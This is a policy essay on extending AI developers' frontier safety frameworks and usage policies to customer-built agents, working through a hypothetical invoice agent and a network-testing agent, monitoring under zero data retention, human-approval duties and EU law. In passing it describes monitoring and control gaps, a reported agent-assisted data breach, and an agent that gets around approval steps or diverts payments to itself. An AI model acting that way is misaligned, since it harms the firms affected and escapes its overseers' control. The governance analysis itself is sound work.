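# Proposals to extend frontier safety frameworks to agents that customers build and run

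## How businesses build agents on frontier models

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. These companies are *developers*. The model stays on the developer's servers, and customers' software sends text to it and gets text back through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to send requests to another). A business that builds or runs an agent on a model it did not train is a *deployer*.

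An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, with limited human direction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, and from traditional software, which does what its code specifies. An agent can act directly on the world, for instance on a flight-booking website, and can adapt to instructions that leave out many details.

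Developers also publish *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that set out which safeguards a model needs if it has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks contain little about the agents that customers build. Researchers and companies have proposed filling this gap with duties written into usage policies, identity checks, tiers of access, signed statements from deployers, and monitoring. How well any of these could work depends on what a developer can see and do, which is easiest to judge by following one request through the whole system.

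### An invoice agent at a 40-person firm

A hypothetical firm with 40 employees receives its suppliers' invoices by email. A staff programmer has written software that runs overnight, gives a frontier model the day's invoices and the firm's list of open orders, and lets the model send payments of up to $5,000 each through the firm's bank. Nobody approves individual payments, but the finance manager reads a summary in the morning.

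This is *high-autonomy use*, meaning that the agent runs for a long time, acts on outside systems, or does both, without a person approving each step. The invoice agent does both, though it is an ordinary application.

Each run follows an instruction from the user, here the finance manager, who some months ago told the software to pay every invoice that matches an order. A timer or an arriving email starts the software at two in the morning, without anyone typing anything. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, lists six business platforms whose agents also start on an event, such as a new email or a database change, and then often work with no human involvement until the task is over.

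The firm's software next assembles a request and sends it to the API. The request contains a system prompt (standing instructions that the deployer writes and sends with every request), the text of the invoices, and descriptions of the tools the model may use, such as "look up order" and "send payment". The model's reply may include a tool call, a structured line specifying an action for the software to run, such as "send payment" with a given account number and the sum of $4,180. The model has no connection to the bank, so the firm's software checks the call against whatever limits the programmer wrote and passes the order on. The software includes the bank's response in the next request, the model picks another step, and the loop continues until no invoices are left.

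The $5,000 limit is therefore in the firm's own code. The developer did not write it, cannot inspect it, and may never learn that it exists unless the prompt mentions it. The limit also caps each payment but not the night's total, so forty mistaken payments just under it would cost the firm nearly $200,000.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the finance manager) | The morning summary, and a log of actions if the software keeps one | The goal and the standing instruction | The next run, and the current one if the software has a stop control |
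| Deployer (the firm) | Every prompt, tool call and bank reply | The system prompt, tools, limits, approval steps and choice of model | Any action before it reaches the bank |
| Cloud reseller, if the firm buys through one | The firm's account and, depending on the terms, its traffic | Its own conditions and filters | The firm's access through that platform |
| Developer | Each request and reply in passing; afterwards, only what it keeps | The model's training, its refusals and the usage rules | A single reply, or all access under its control |
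| Bank | The payment order | Its own checks and limits | The payment |

### What the developer can see

The developer's servers briefly hold nearly everything the model works with: the instructions, the invoices, the proposed payment and the bank replies that the software forwards. But the developer has to ask the deployer whether the $4,180 went to a real supplier, and whether a person looked at the order before it went to the bank, because its servers don't hold that information.

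How much of a customer's data the developer keeps depends on the contract. According to its documentation for API customers, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Customers can apply for *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. Customers who get it take on responsibility for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies, which shifts part of the enforcement to the deployer.

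Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps an image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material, and it reserves the right to end zero retention for particular customers' use of particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Several features, including the API's dedicated agents endpoint, cannot run under zero retention because they need to store data. The invoice firm can avoid that restriction by running the agent loop in its own software and using the API only for the model's replies. If the agent sends data to outside tool servers, the operators of those servers set their own retention rules.

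Zero retention matters more for agents than for chatbots because a harmful pattern may be spread over many requests. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that some serious risks may become visible only across multiple interactions, while its existing safety systems compatible with zero retention evaluate each interaction separately. In the invoice case, a request to pay $4,900 to a new account looks ordinary. Thirty such requests to the same new account in one night would look suspicious, but a check that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect the repetition.

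OpenAI is testing an automated system meant to catch such patterns without retaining the content. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that Anthropic instead required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention. Anthropic has since moved to soften that rule.

All this assumes that the firm buys directly from the developer. It could instead buy access through a cloud reseller or use an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

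Many small firms would rent an agent-building platform instead of writing the software themselves, which adds another company to the chain. Staufer and colleagues describe one such platform, HubSpot's Breeze, which runs only on OpenAI models. Business users fill in templates and choose which actions need approval. Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start on automatic triggers can run in the background without it. Neither the platform nor its customers can fully see or control what the other contributes, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. The researchers found no documented way to stop a run for four agents in their survey, including Breeze. On some business platforms, the only options are to halt every agent or withdraw the deployment.

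### What outsiders know about deployed agents

The same survey provides the best available count of how much companies disclose about their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information on each of the 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Eight of those items covered safety, evaluation and social impact, making 240 safety entries across the 30 agents, and they found no public information for 135 of them. Business platforms, the category closest to the invoice agent, had the largest share of blank entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

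Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The paper's findings and discussion both give four, but one of its case studies lists only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product.) The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23.

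All four documented agents come from companies that train the underlying model. None of the surveyed agents built on another company's model has a comparable document. This leaves a gap, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which a safety evaluation of the model alone doesn't cover.

The numbers measure disclosure rather than safety. The researchers used only public material and ran no tests of their own, and a company may do careful internal work that it never publishes. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Their selection rules also exclude internal company tools and agents built for a single domain, and the invoice agent is both. I expect there is even less public information about such agents, though no one has measured this.

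Almost all the agents in the survey run on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a rule adopted by those three companies would cover most of them. But nine of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different suppliers, which makes it easier for users to leave a developer whose rules they dislike.

Evidence of actual harm is scarcer. On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, described the first notification it had received of a personal data breach allegedly carried out with an AI agent (*Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*). According to the notification, the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in successfully. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own, found one, and was able to alter personal data and open invoices.

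The AEPD cautioned that it had not yet analyzed this account, which came from the affected organization. It added that one case does not establish a statistical trend, and that the use of a particular model does not mean an attacker compromised the model or its supplier. According to a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the agency had not named the organization or the model, or said when its review would end.

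The case is suggestive but narrow evidence about customers' agents. It concerns an outsider who allegedly used an agent in an attack, so it does not show how often an honest firm's agent pays the wrong account. Because the model is unnamed, it is also unclear whether the attacker used an API account that a developer could have checked and closed, or an open-weight model that no developer could have switched off. These two possibilities call for quite different remedies.

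### The first proposal to divide the duties

The idea that each party in the chain should have its own duties goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer and the user. In one example, a user asks an assistant for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and ends up with an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld authority to buy, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Since each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they propose agreed baseline practices for judging who fell short.

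Much of the work falls to the deployer. The deployer or the user should test whether the agent suits its task, because small error rates compound over many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes all 20 correctly only about 82% of the time. Deployers should give users a record of what the agent did, and can make an agent pause periodically until a human reauthorizes it. The developer's main role is to shape the model's default behavior, for example by having it assume that users would rather not spend their money.

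The paper recommends that a human approve large, irreversible payments. It doesn't specify what amount counts as large or how a deployer or user should decide which actions need approval. A 40-person firm, for example, would still have to judge whether $5,000 is large. The paper also acknowledges that a manager who must approve many payments quickly will stop considering each one.

Shavit and colleagues also explained why deployers might neglect their share of the safeguards. Using a second model to check the first could double the cost of running an agent, or more, and deployers in a competitive market may cut back on monitoring to undercut one another. This is probably the best reason for someone other than the deployer to insist on safeguards, and the developer is an obvious candidate because the agent cannot work without its model.

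The paper describes its three roles as a way of thinking and says they don't fix who is responsible, which may shift with the setting. A diagnostic agent in a hospital may put more responsibility on the doctor, while the same agent sold as a consumer app may put more on the app's maker. One company can also hold more than one role. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI supplies the model and also hosts the infrastructure that connects it to tools, so it shares the deployer's role with the business that built the app. The invoice firm runs its own loop and its own tools, so it doesn't share that role with its model's developer. The paper leaves open, among other questions, how to divide responsibility for an agent's behavior when the developer may never have intended its model for that system. This question matters for the invoice firm, because the developer of its model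 probably doesn't know the agent exists.

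## What safety frameworks say about customers' agents, and how they could be extended

Frontier safety frameworks address harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The invoice agent caused nearly $200,000 in damage on its worst night, about a millionth of that amount.

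Most customers' agents therefore fall outside the frameworks and are covered by developers' usage policies instead. The frameworks matter for a smaller group of customers, whose agents could contribute to a catastrophe if given the right tools. For example, a hypothetical security company might connect a frontier model to scanning and hacking tools and let it test clients' networks overnight, with nobody approving each step. The company uses the same API as the invoice firm, and possibly the same model. But if its agent goes beyond the agreed targets, or the company is a front for criminals, the agent could cause the kind of damage the frameworks address.

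### What the current texts contain

In a safety framework, a developer makes promises about its own conduct. The framework affects customers only through their contracts with the developer or through controls that the developer builds into its service.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) mentions such contracts once. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. A security company that signs up for the standard API is unlikely to have a major contract.

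Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework went further. Their ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) deployment standard was a set of protections against misuse of more dangerous models, above all for making weapons. Anthropic had to document how a model would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such requirement. The change notes for versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention removing it, so Anthropic almost certainly dropped it in the February 2026 rewrite. That rewrite replaced lists of required controls for future models with a general requirement for strong arguments that the risk is low, because Anthropic had found the lists "overly rigid".

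The ASL-3 protections remain, and Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" them. They include classifiers that automatically block dangerous requests and answers, and access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers. On its page tracking the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for such access. Anthropic would vet a potential partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefits of its intended use, to compensate for adjusting the usual safeguards. Everyone else on the API would get the standard safeguards. Anthropic would vet the security company if it wanted looser filters, but not merely because its agent runs all night unsupervised.

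One threat in Anthropic's policy could arise inside a customer's organization. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this mostly within AI companies for now, but says it may come to apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings. The policy's measures against it include internal compartmentalization, code review and monitoring of internal use. If a government ministry used the model, the ministry would have to apply most of these measures itself, and the policy has no procedure for getting it to do so.

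OpenAI's framework offers more to build on. It has two danger levels, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur and how well its safeguards would prevent it. The report can argue that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm, which the framework calls "trust-based access". OpenAI needs to know something about its customers to support that argument, but it can rely on the model's refusals and on monitoring instead.

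The framework also lists five possible arguments that a misaligned model (one that pursues harmful aims of its own) won't cause severe harm. Two of them are that humans and other AI systems oversee its actions effectively, and that it lacks the permissions to do damage. In a customer's agent, the customer sets the permissions and decides whether a human is watching. OpenAI can therefore make these arguments with confidence for its own products, but for the security company's agent it has to rely on assumptions about permissions and oversight.

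OpenAI's framework treats "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, only as a research category, so it does not trigger safeguards by itself. If a model with that ability is also High or Critical in one of the three main areas, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. The framework may soon change, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring across "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI did not promise complete coverage for customers' tool-using agents.

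Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* deals most directly with tools. Meta tests a model together with the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) available for the planned deployment. If Meta re-releases a model with changes, such as code execution or agent scaffolding, that materially increase its dangerous capabilities, it publishes a new risk report. A model with smaller changes keeps its earlier risk rating. Changes made by a customer do not trigger a new report. Meta plans to keep giving deployers guidance through resources such as its Developer Use Guide, but the framework does not require them to follow it.

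### How specific the commitments are

Frameworks are often vague even about the developer's own conduct. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each score.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 51%, more than double the median but still far from what the researchers expect of a high-risk industry. For risk treatment, which includes deployment safeguards such as filters and usage monitoring, the median was 21%, and a company that combined the best practices would score 54%.

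These scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring required subjective judgment. Their study first appeared before Anthropic's rewrite, so the scores may not match the current texts.

Its most useful finding for deployers is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A rule that a developer "may require additional customer safeguards as appropriate" would have the same weakness, because no outsider could tell whether the developer had kept it. An extension that named specific controls would be easier to check but harder for developers to accept.

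### A four-step extension

The first step is to tie specific customer controls to a capability threshold. For example, once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, a customer who wants to connect it to hacking tools without step-by-step approval could first have to pass an identity check, sign a statement about which systems the model may test, and consent to monitoring. The rule needs to depend on both capability and type of use. If it depended on capability alone, the invoice firm would face the same checks as the security company just because it chose the same model.

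OpenAI already does something like this for a specialized product. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers in its tier for authorized security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity.

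General-purpose models are a harder case because their danger depends partly on the tools and access that customers give them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, rated the company's general-purpose model Astra as Critical because "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

Next, the developer would write down what it assumes about deployers. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case for a model sold through an API might assume that deployers keep logs, restrict the agent's permissions and have a person approve dangerous actions. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI already records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification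 may no longer hold" when it accepts a risk. One such condition could be that fewer than a given share of deployers use approval steps.

A safety case can underestimate risk if it wrongly assumes that every deployer uses a safeguard. For example, suppose human approval stops 90% of an agent's harmful actions. If every deployer uses it, as the safety case assumes, the remaining risk is 10% of what it would be without approval. If only half do, and all deployers' agents are otherwise alike, the remaining risk is 55%, or five and a half times the safety case's estimate. The estimate would be wrong by this factor even if the developer had tested its model perfectly.

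The third step is to retest the model when customers' tools make it more capable. Some of OpenAI's thresholds depend on tools. For example, a model can reach Critical in biology by completing the full process of making a biological threat, without human intervention, when connected to the necessary equipment. A developer can't rule that out by testing only with the equipment in its own lab.

Testing every customer's agent would be impossible. A developer could instead group tools into classes, such as network attack tools or laboratory robots, and run its tests again when a new class appears or an existing one improves sharply. An automated check could recognize a new class from the tool descriptions in a single API request, even under zero data retention. The check would miss a new class if a deployer puts everything behind one vague tool called "run command", as many honest programmers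 do for convenience.

Developers might reply that they already test for this. OpenAI, for example, aims to use the best available scaffolds in its evaluations and treats the results as a lower limit on what the model can do. This answers the concern well for common tools that anyone can download, but less well for a customer's private database of software flaws or an automated laboratory, which OpenAI can't easily reproduce.

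In the last step, deployers would report incidents to the developer. OpenAI's governance framework lists several ways the company might learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators and the press. All the outside channels depend on someone choosing to report the incident. An extension would add a contract term requiring deployers to report certain events within a set time, such as when an agent goes outside its instructions to attack a system or gets around an approval step. OpenAI already checks whether it must pass incidents on to the authorities, so a customer's report could reach a regulator that would otherwise never hear of the incident.

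Deployers may fear that they will lose access or be sued if they report an incident, so developers would probably need to promise not to cut off customers who report honest mistakes. Requiring deployers to report incidents also wouldn't help when the deployer is the attacker. In the Spanish case described earlier, the account of the incident came from the organization whose data the agent allegedly altered, so a reporting channel open only to customers would have missed it.

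It is unclear whether one developer would take these steps before its rivals did. Under existing frameworks, a rival's actions could lead a developer to either strengthen or weaken its safeguards. Anthropic says it will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard greatly reduces the relevant risks and costs Anthropic no more to implement. So if OpenAI introduced customer controls that clearly worked, Anthropic would have some obligation to follow. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards, which could include customer checks, if even one rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

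### What the law adds

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that used frontier safety frameworks as a foundation.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The four steps might therefore have some legal force. If a developer's framework promised identity checks for certain customers and the developer skipped them, California might be able to fine it. The developer would pay the fine, not the deployer whose agent did the harm.

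Whether a promise can lead to fines depends partly on which document contains it. Anthropic says it handles SB 53's requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, while OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the basis for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The prospect of fines gives a developer a reason to put customer controls only in the voluntary document, or to word them loosely.

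In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. METR (2025), a research organization that tests frontier models, has drafted a sample framework with headings for monitoring a model after release, preparing for serious incidents and updating the risk report. Developers need information from deployers to do all three well.

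OpenAI's governance framework is both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU code, and it sets a lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also treats any autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it as loss of control. An invoice agent that diverted payments to itself would be engaging in that type of conduct, but the invoice firm's loss would have to be about 5,000 times larger to reach the financial threshold.

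### Regulating the deployer directly

Governments could also put duties on the companies that build on a model, instead of relying on its developer to police them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers this option for companies that fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or otherwise modify it.

Williams and colleagues' case for regulating downstream companies directly is that these companies can make a model more capable or remove its safety features, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. But the companies are varied and their number is large and growing quickly, so regulating them would be hard and could stifle innovation. Governments could instead require the original developer to limit risky modifications, clarify how existing liability law applies, or issue voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues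 expect rules on original developers to be necessary, and think direct rules may also be warranted where downstream companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

The invoice firm and the security company write prompts and connect tools but don't modify their models, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to them. The practical objection is stronger in their case, since connecting a tool takes far less skill than fine-tuning and many more businesses do it. But relying on the original developer is also less attractive. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's API, the developer runs the training and can inspect the data or refuse the job. It has no such control over tools that run in the customer's own software. This lack of control is a reason to consider direct rules, alongside the four steps, for the few deployers whose tools are as dangerous as the security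 company's.

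## Human-approval and disclosure duties in usage policies

Every deployer has to follow the developer's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and uses allowed only under certain conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI both published new versions in October 2026. For certain uses, both companies now require a person to review the model's output, and Anthropic also requires deployers to tell people that AI was involved. These are the most specific duties that developers currently place on ordinary customers.

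### How a usage policy binds a deployer

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including customers who buy access through a cloud provider or an authorized reseller. It also covers the end users of products built on Anthropic's model, Claude. If the invoice firm's agent ran on Claude, the policy would have applied to the firm from its first request.

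Those end users usually have no contract with Anthropic, so the deployer must pass the rules on in its own terms. A *flow-down clause* is a contract term that requires a customer to impose the same duty on its own customers. The law firm Marks & Clerk (2026), in *Be Nice To Claude*, warned that a company with a customer-facing chatbot could be exposed by its users' behavior, and advised such companies to check whether their own terms cover this.

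Developers combine automated systems with human review to look for breaches, as Google does according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation to warn a customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it or close its account. A request that triggers one of Anthropic's automatic blocks does not by itself count as a violation. The warning and the limit appear to be new. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-generated summary on a site that tracks companies' terms, lists them among the 2026 changes. Milder sanctions matter to a small firm because a suspension would stop its invoice payments that same night.

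OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include loss of access as a penalty and let customers appeal. OpenAI used to check applications before they went live. According to its changelog, it dropped this approval step in October 2022 and two weeks later stopped requiring builders to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. The 2026 version requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. This requirement does not cover applications that only use a model for their own features, so OpenAI may never learn what an ordinary deployer has built.

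### What the three policies require

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Effective 12 November 2026 | Effective 20 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| Human review | A qualified person reviews recommendations in 11 areas before anyone acts on them | A human reviews high-stakes actions in sensitive areas; a licensed professional takes part in tailored advice that requires a license | A human supervises automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains |
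| Telling people about AI | Required for high-risk advice and decisions, and for consumer-facing chatbots and agents | No general duty, but bans on deceit and impersonation | No general duty, but a ban on deceptively presenting output as solely human work |
| Agents | Deployers are responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems | No separate clause, but the review duty covers "actions" and "transactions" | No separate clause |
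| Business uses | Exempt if they don't advise or decide about a specific individual | No stated exemption | No stated exemption |

Anthropic's version is by far the most detailed. Its 11 areas are legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to judge the output, a license where legally required, and the authority to change the recommendation, and remains responsible for the result. Some areas include everyday management tasks. Employment covers setting shifts, for example, so a café owner whose agent draws up next week's rota needs a qualified person to review it before it is used.

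OpenAI's rule is shorter and in one respect broader. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review. The 2026 text instead covers "high-stakes actions", explicitly including transactions and submissions. The new wording suits agents better, because an agent may do harm by sending a form or a payment without deciding anything about anyone. But OpenAI does not define who counts as a reviewer or how closely that person has to look.

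Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the subject in a single line, which gives employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare as examples. It requires "human supervision", which could mean approving each decision or only monitoring the system.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require human approval for the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not in any of the 11 areas. It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy does. Financial activities are on its list of sensitive areas, but it requires review only if an action materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". Sending $4,180 to the wrong account could count if the money was owed to a self-employed plumber, but probably wouldn't if it was owed to a large wholesaler. OpenAI sets no minimum amount. Google's rule almost certainly doesn't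 apply.

The security company whose agent tests clients' networks overnight has even fewer duties. Anthropic's policy forbids it to look for weaknesses in a system without the owner's authorization, but doesn't require anyone to approve the agent's steps once the owner has agreed. OpenAI lists critical infrastructure as a sensitive area, so a test of an electricity company's network might need human review, while a test of a retailer's probably wouldn't. The review duties are meant to protect individuals from bad advice and unfair decisions, and they mostly don't cover the agents that could cause a catastrophe.

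All three developers also allow exceptions. Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, and Google may make them where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

### Whether business customers are exempt

Anthropic has changed its answer to this question twice. In *Updating our Usage Policy*, it set high-risk requirements for organizations whose use of the API affected healthcare decisions or legal guidance, and its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, had a section on them. In its August *Usage policy update* (2025), the company wrote that the requirements applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses.

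Under the 2026 policy, the duties depend instead on whether the output advises or decides about a specific individual. Under the 2025 wording, a vendor that sells hiring software to employers could argue that its rankings went from one business to another and never reached a consumer. Under the new wording, a qualified reviewer must check the ranking of job applicants, and the employer must tell the applicants that AI was used. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but for this vendor the change looks larger than that.

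The list also no longer includes journalism, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

The separate rule for chatbots and agents is harder to apply to businesses. Anthropic requires "consumer-facing chatbots or AI agents that communicate directly with external users" to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Suppose the invoice agent also emailed suppliers to ask about unclear bills. The firm would have to tell suppliers that they were corresponding with software if "consumer-facing" describes only chatbots, but not if it describes agents too. In either case, the agent may not claim to be human.

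### The same duties in EU law

The EU AI Act contains similar duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output and stopping it. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, so a business that builds a hiring agent on somebody else's model can be a provider. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and in many cases to tell individuals that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with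 people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Anthropic requires a person to approve each decision in the 11 areas its usage policy lists, with some exceptions, while the EU AI Act generally does not. Anthropic's list also includes personal legal, tax and investment advice, which the Act's high-risk list largely leaves out. As written, then, a European deployer's contract imposes a stricter review duty than the law does. The law has better means of enforcement, however, since authorities can demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties.

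The contract duties also took effect before the Act's. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 50 is not a high-risk duty, and the Act set its starting date at 2 August 2026. For roughly a year, a European employer that screens applicants with Claude will owe Anthropic a human review even though Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply.

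In the United States, these policies overlap with some state laws. Illinois prohibits AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers the service, and Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* notes that Nevada and Utah have similar laws. The firm considers these laws closely aligned with the developers' revised policies.

### Whether human approval works for agents

Anthropic requires review of the final recommendation but not the steps leading to it. An agent can search files, compare documents and draft notes unsupervised because the policy excludes internal research and drafting. This reduces the number of approvals, though there can still be many.

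Suppose a recruiter's agent reads applications overnight and recommends 600 rejections. Checking them would take a reviewer 20 hours at two minutes each, or an hour and 40 minutes at ten seconds each. Anthropic's policy requires the reviewer to "meaningfully review" each recommendation but sets no minimum time or method, so a recruiter who bought the agent to save labor has a reason to prefer the faster review. If 30 of the rejections are mistakes, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves six in place and a hurried one who catches 10% leaves 27, but the recruiter's records would show 600 reviewed rejections either way.

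Shavit and colleagues made the same point about managers who have to approve too many payments. EU legislators also recognized the problem in Article 14, which says overseers should be able to guard against *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Agents probably make the problem worse. The reviewer often sees a summary that the agent wrote, and if the agent overlooked a page of someone's application, the summary won't mention it. Reviewers can also agree with one click but have to open the file to disagree.

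A deployer could test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch, or by having them judge a sample of cases before they see the agent's recommendation. None of the three policies requires any such test, so a deployer can formally comply even if its reviewers catch almost no errors.

Anthropic's exceptions for favorable decisions are a more practical way to reduce the review load. Where the law allows, an agent can pay an insurance claim or grant a public benefit without review if the outcome is wholly favorable to the individual. An insurer whose agent recommends paying 800 of 1,000 claims in full would have to review only the other 200, so the same staff could spend five times as long on each. The exceptions protect claimants but not the insurer, since a fraudster who learns to fool the agent would be paid without a person seeing the claim.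 The exceptions don't extend to hiring, where approving one candidate usually means rejecting another.

Anthropic's 2026 policy sets different requirements for hardware that could hurt someone, such as a vehicle or a robot arm. If a model's output controls the hardware without human approval of each action, the policy requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment itself, or a controller that the model's output can't change, must enforce any limits needed for safety, such as limits on speed or temperature.

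This clause is probably a better starting point for rules on high-autonomy agents than the review clause, because a limit in a controller works as well on the six-hundredth action as on the first. The invoice firm's $5,000 cap is the same kind of control, but Anthropic doesn't require one for payments. A rule modeled on the hardware clause could also require a cap on the night's total, enforced outside the model, and a stop control. For the security company, it could require blocking the agent's traffic to any network address not on a fixed list.

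Such limits catch only what their author foresaw. For example, a payment of $4,900 to a fraudster's account is within the cap. It might be sensible to combine hard limits on all actions with human review of the few unusual ones, such as the first payment to a new account. The reviewer would then have perhaps three cases a night and enough time to phone the supplier.

### What a clause can do when nobody can see the reviewer

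The main objection to approval duties is that the developer can't tell whether anyone reviewed the agent's recommendations and has to rely on what the deployer reports. For example, a recruiter's software may show a recommendation to a person for ten minutes, or it may approve every recommendation automatically and record a reviewer's name.

Defenders of such clauses can reply that they are still useful. If an unreviewed agent harms someone and this becomes public, the developer has grounds to suspend the deployer without proving that it intended harm. This adds only modestly to the developer's power, because OpenAI already reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. The main benefit is that deployers know in advance what may lead to losing access. The clause also makes it harder for the developer to ignore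 a breach.

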